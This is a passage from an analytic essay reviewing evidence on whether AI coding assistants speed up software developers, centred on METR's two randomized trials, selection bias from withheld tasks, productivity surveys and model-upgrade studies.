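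The fifth cause is the size and complexity of the projects, but the evidence for it is mostly developers' comments. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. One participant said that in a big reorganization of the code, AI "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Old, large projects also tend to accumulate unwritten rules, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of unwritten context, and Becker and colleagues had no small, new projects for comparison.

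Under the break-even condition, c + qL < pH, familiarity and unwritten context could turn a saving into a loss. Familiarity lowers H, the time the developer needs without AI. Unwritten context lowers p, because the developer has to reject the AI's work more often. Suppose instructing the AI and reviewing its work takes 30 minutes, and the developer catches every error. The table gives the change in completion time as a fraction of H, which is c/H − p.

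| | Developer new to the code (H = 120 minutes) | Developer who knows it (H = 60 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the context it needs (p = 0.5) | −25% | 0% |
| AI lacks unwritten context (p = 0.3) | −5% | +20% |

The numbers are invented, but checking takes the same effort and is equally reliable in all four cases. Neither familiarity nor missing context alone causes a slowdown here, but together they cause one about as large as METR measured.

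A newcomer may be worse off than the table suggests. Newcomers don't know about the old data format either, so they may accept the change that an expert would reject. The missing context then raises q, the share of false passes, instead of lowering p.

### Earlier experiments with set tasks

Two earlier experiments found that AI saved programmers time, whereas METR found that it slowed them down. In 2022, Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave Copilot to about half of them, chosen at random. The programmers could see the 12 tests their program had to pass, and they were timed until it passed them all. Among the 70 who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is 56% less time, with a wide confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

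In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task. The engineers had to add a service that records messages from a product, starting from ten files they had never seen. The task again ended when all tests passed. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it. After adjustment for seniority, hours spent coding and prior use of AI, the estimated reduction in time was 21%, but the interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more.

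The contrast with METR's trial appears to support the verifiability account, since AI saved time where tests defined success completely but not where the work also had to satisfy a reviewer. However, the two trials stopped timing at different points in the work, which could matter a great deal. The Google engineers saved 18 minutes on average, less than the 26 minutes METR thought it would take to repair AI code that had passed its tests. These figures come from different tasks, though, and code written without AI might have needed repairs too.

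Familiarity with the code could also explain why AI sped up developers in the earlier experiments but slowed METR's participants. The freelancers started with almost no code and the Google engineers worked on code they didn't know, while METR's participants had years of experience with theirs. Better tools can't explain the savings in the earlier experiments, since METR's participants had newer and more capable models. Inexperience with AI is a weak explanation for the slowdown, because the freelancers saved more than half their time after a one-minute introduction to Copilot, although Copilot is a simpler tool than an agent.

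Familiarity with the particular code is a more convincing explanation than general programming skill. Peng and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained more from AI. But at Google, Paradis and colleagues found hints that senior engineers and those who spent more time coding gained more, although these differences could be due to chance. If skill alone made AI less useful, those engineers should have tended to gain less.

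Researchers could test whether familiarity or the demands of review better explain the slowdown by having the same developers work on both their own projects and similar ones they don't know. For each task, they would record how long it takes for the tests to pass and for a maintainer to accept the change. If AI saved time up to the first point but not the second, gaps in the tests would be the better explanation. Familiarity would be the better explanation if AI saved time only on unfamiliar projects.

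### Machine learning code

Four of the named projects in METR's trial are machine learning libraries, and they account for 40 of the 246 tasks: 17 from Flair (language processing), 11 from scikit-learn (general machine learning), 10 from GPT-NeoX (training large language models), and 2 from Hugging Face's Transformers. Most of the other tasks came from ordinary software, such as a compiler and a web browser engine, though three anonymous projects may include more machine learning.

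Forty tasks are too few to estimate AI's effect on machine learning work separately. If they varied as much as the rest, the margin of error would be about two and a half times as large as for the whole trial. Even if AI had no effect on these tasks, chance could easily produce a measured change between −32% and +47%. Anthony was faster with AI on GPT-NeoX, but that result comes from one developer's ten tasks.

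The result probably applies best to the software an AI company has used for years to train its models. Such code is often large, and its maintainers know many things about it that nobody has written down. Engineering Enablement reports Anthony's view that the type of task matters more than the codebase or the team, and that models of the time handled documentation, tests and reorganizing code much better than new functions. If that is right, the effect would vary by task even within one library.

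AI is more likely to save time on a script for a single new experiment, because the script is usually short, has few unwritten rules to follow, and may never go through review. Its author may also be using a method for the first time. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large speedups on small new projects. But research scripts often have few tests, and a mistake in one can distort an experiment's result without causing a crash. A researcher could therefore finish the code sooner, then lose the time saved when the result turns out to be wrong after a training run that took days.

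## Did the slowdown persist with newer AI tools?

The slowdown probably did not persist. In METR's second experiment, which used AI tools from late 2025, developers seem to have finished tasks slightly faster with AI than without it. But METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe the experiment, which began in August 2025. It covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, a random draw determined whether a developer could use AI on each task. By then, many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

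| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR reports a "speedup of -18%" for returning developers. The minus sign refers to completion time, so tasks took 18% less time with AI. A blog post, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), corrects people who cited the experiment as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The intervals for both groups of developers include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

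If familiarity and unwritten context caused the original slowdown, one might expect AI to help more on the newer projects. The new recruits saved less time than the returning developers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Tasks that developers withheld

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Random assignment can't correct for this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

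Suppose ten developers each have ten tasks, and every task takes 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts three of each developer's tasks to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the other seven. The true average with AI is 76 minutes, a change of −24%. The table shows what the trial would measure if some developers withheld the three tasks where AI helps.

| Who withholds those tasks | Tasks in the trial | Measured change |
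|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | −24% |
| Four of the ten developers | 88 | −16% |
| All ten developers | 70 | 0% |

In the middle row, only 12 of the 100 tasks are missing, yet the measured saving shrinks by about a third. The result is correct for the tasks in the trial, but it understates how much AI helps with the developers' work as a whole. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

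Some developers stayed out of the experiment. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI for half of their tasks. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers who stayed out are probably those who expect the most from AI, though the first trial showed that people who expect a lot from AI don't always save time with it.

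### Problems with the recorded times

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were taking longest, the average time without AI came out too low, which made AI look less useful than it was.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent works alone for another 40. The task takes 25% longer with AI if we count all 50 minutes, but 75% less time if we count only the developer's ten. Counting all 50 overstates the developer's time if they did useful work while the agent ran, and counting only ten understates it if they waited.

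The quality of the finished work sometimes differed too, for example in how many tests or how much documentation developers wrote. METR considers these problems less serious than the withheld tasks and believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That seems likely, but timing errors and quality differences could bias the result in either direction.

### Where the savings were largest

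An independent reanalysis suggests that withholding tasks affected the estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled the returning and new developers and found that AI saved about 6% of the time overall. Developers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before the random assignment. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the other tasks.

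This fits the first trial, where developers also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with. If their forecasts are informative, AI probably saves more time on the tasks they refused to do without it than on the ones they submitted. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because it showed a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be partly chance.

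TFD also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and the largest was a saving of 25%. To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It also assumed that the missing tasks had the larger savings seen on tasks with high forecasts, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. Under these assumptions, the overall saving rises to about 20%.

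TFD uses assumptions chosen to favor a large saving, but its method can only extrapolate from gains that appear in the data. If a task takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, AI saves 90% of the time. If developers withheld many such tasks, the true saving could be well above 20%.

### Speed and value

People report far larger gains than these. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI, a 67% cut in completion time. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

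The two measures differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, while AI makes no difference to the rest of their work. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

times as long. Yet if the website isn't worth much, the week's work is hardly more valuable than before. Without AI, the person would simply not have built it.

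METR warns that even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how much participants in the first trial had overestimated. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

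Respondents also estimated the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The increase suggests that AI became more useful, but respondents gave both estimates at the same time, so the earlier one relies on memory.

Records of AI use have a similar bias. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time people actually spent, these estimates implied time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people mostly give an agent the tasks that suit it.

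Code output is another doubtful measure of value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

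### More code and slower reviews

Two large studies from 2026 used pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review, to measure what companies' developers produce with agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted through the four months of the study. These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the added effect of agents. But they chose whether to use the agents, and the study didn't time their work.

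Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar increase in code but little sign of more finished software. They compared 718 companies that adopted AI at different times. Agents raised pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. The number of resolved issues, which counts only work that has reached users, rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues don't seem to have become larger, so a change in their size probably isn't hiding an increase in output.

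Review was the bottleneck after companies adopted agents. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's experiments don't include reviewers' time, so if the same thing happened in open-source projects, the total time saved was less than the time the developer saved. This fits the verifiability account fairly well, since agents sped up work that tests can check but gave people more to judge.

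### Can checkability explain the change?

The returning developers are the most useful group for testing whether checkability explains AI speedups. In both trials, they did real tasks on existing open-source projects, with the same kinds of tests and human review. Yet AI's estimated effect on their task time went from a 19% increase to an 18% decrease. If checkability alone determined how much time AI saves, the effect should have stayed about the same.

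The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 in the second, a drop of about 31%. The intervals around both estimates are wide, but if their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly 5% to 50%, which excludes zero. The evidence that AI became more helpful is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it saved time in the second trial. The comparison is imperfect because the first ratio covers all 16 original developers, only ten of whom returned.

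Under the break-even condition, a better model could reverse the slowdown by producing more acceptable outputs or needing less guidance. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, AI slowed the developer by 20% because instruction and review took 30 minutes and only 30% of the outputs were acceptable. To save 18% of the time without reducing instruction and review, 68% of the outputs would have to be acceptable. If instruction and review took only 20 minutes, 51% would be enough. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that later models could do vastly more with less guidance, which suggests that both the acceptance rate and the time spent on instruction and review improved.

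A difference in reliability, meaning how often a model's work is good enough to accept, could thus explain the change even if checkability stayed the same. But other things also changed between the trials.

The tasks in the two periods may have differed more than they appear to. Once they had agents, some developers chose tasks better suited to AI. Withholding tasks would have left fewer such tasks in the sample. Nobody had developers do the same tasks with the tools of both periods, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

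The AI may also have gotten faster feedback, even though the projects' tests were no easier to run. An agent can run the tests and try again without waiting for the developer, as in the kernel benchmark where agents wrote many more correct kernels. Some of the improvement between METR's trials could therefore come from giving AI better access to existing tests, which would support the verifiability account.

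AI can also appear to improve because people get worse at working without it. Suppose a task takes a developer 72 minutes with AI. If they would need 60 minutes alone, AI makes them 20% slower. If they now know the code less well and would need 80 minutes alone, the same AI reduces their time by 10%. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding, so this could happen to people who use them for long enough. It is less likely to explain much of a change that happened within a year among developers who had already worked on their projects for years.

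### Changing only the model

METR later tested the effect of the AI model more directly in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't hold back the work that suits AI best.

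Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The task and the measure of success were identical, so checkability can't explain the difference. The pilot is therefore better evidence than the comparison between METR's two trials that the model matters. However, everyone had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI. Fable 5 may have made fewer mistakes, but it may also have suggested better ways to speed up the script. And because a script's running time is easy to measure, the result provides little evidence about work that is hard to check.

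A study of ordinary software work found much less benefit from stronger models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 before a US export control directive cut off access for 19 days, starting on June 12, 2026. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. The share of the developers' pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

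Hua also looked at ordinary model upgrades during 2026. Developers who switched to a new model merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%. Automated tests and other checks failed about as often as before.

The merge rate had little room to rise, because projects had already merged more than 90% of these pull requests. In a sample of about 2,000, 95% had been merged by the developer who wrote them, so a merge often meant only that the developer was satisfied. Hua also didn't measure working time, so a developer who finished the same number of changes in fewer hours would show no improvement. Still, the weekly counts make a large jump in output from a single upgrade unlikely, at least in the first week.

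The two studies are compatible if a stronger model saves time on a demanding task but makes less difference to routine changes that the weaker model already handles. Under the break-even condition, raising the share of acceptable outputs from 30% to 68% can turn a loss of time into a saving, but raising it further saves little when people already accept 95% of a model's outputs. The early 2025 models in METR's first trial were much closer to 30%.

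### Where the reliability came from

Even if better models explain the change, checkability may have made those models better. Karpathy and Wei would expect training on automatic scores to make AI more reliable at programming. Recent gains fit this expectation. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

On this view, the change from a slowdown to a time saving supports the training half of the account. But it counts against a simpler claim that people often draw from the account, that you can tell whether AI will speed up a task from how easy the task is to check, because AI can slow down or speed up the same task depending on the model.

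Repeating METR's maintainer reviews with newer models would help show how much of the reliability comes from training on tests. If maintainers now accept much more than half of the solutions that pass the tests, models have improved at things the tests don't measure. That improvement would have to come from other kinds of training, or from skills that carry over from checkable work. If models pass more tests but maintainers reject the same share of passing solutions, automatic scoring is the more likely source of the reliability. Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision after companies adopted agents, which slightly supports the second possibility, although developers may also have read the code less carefully before submitting it.
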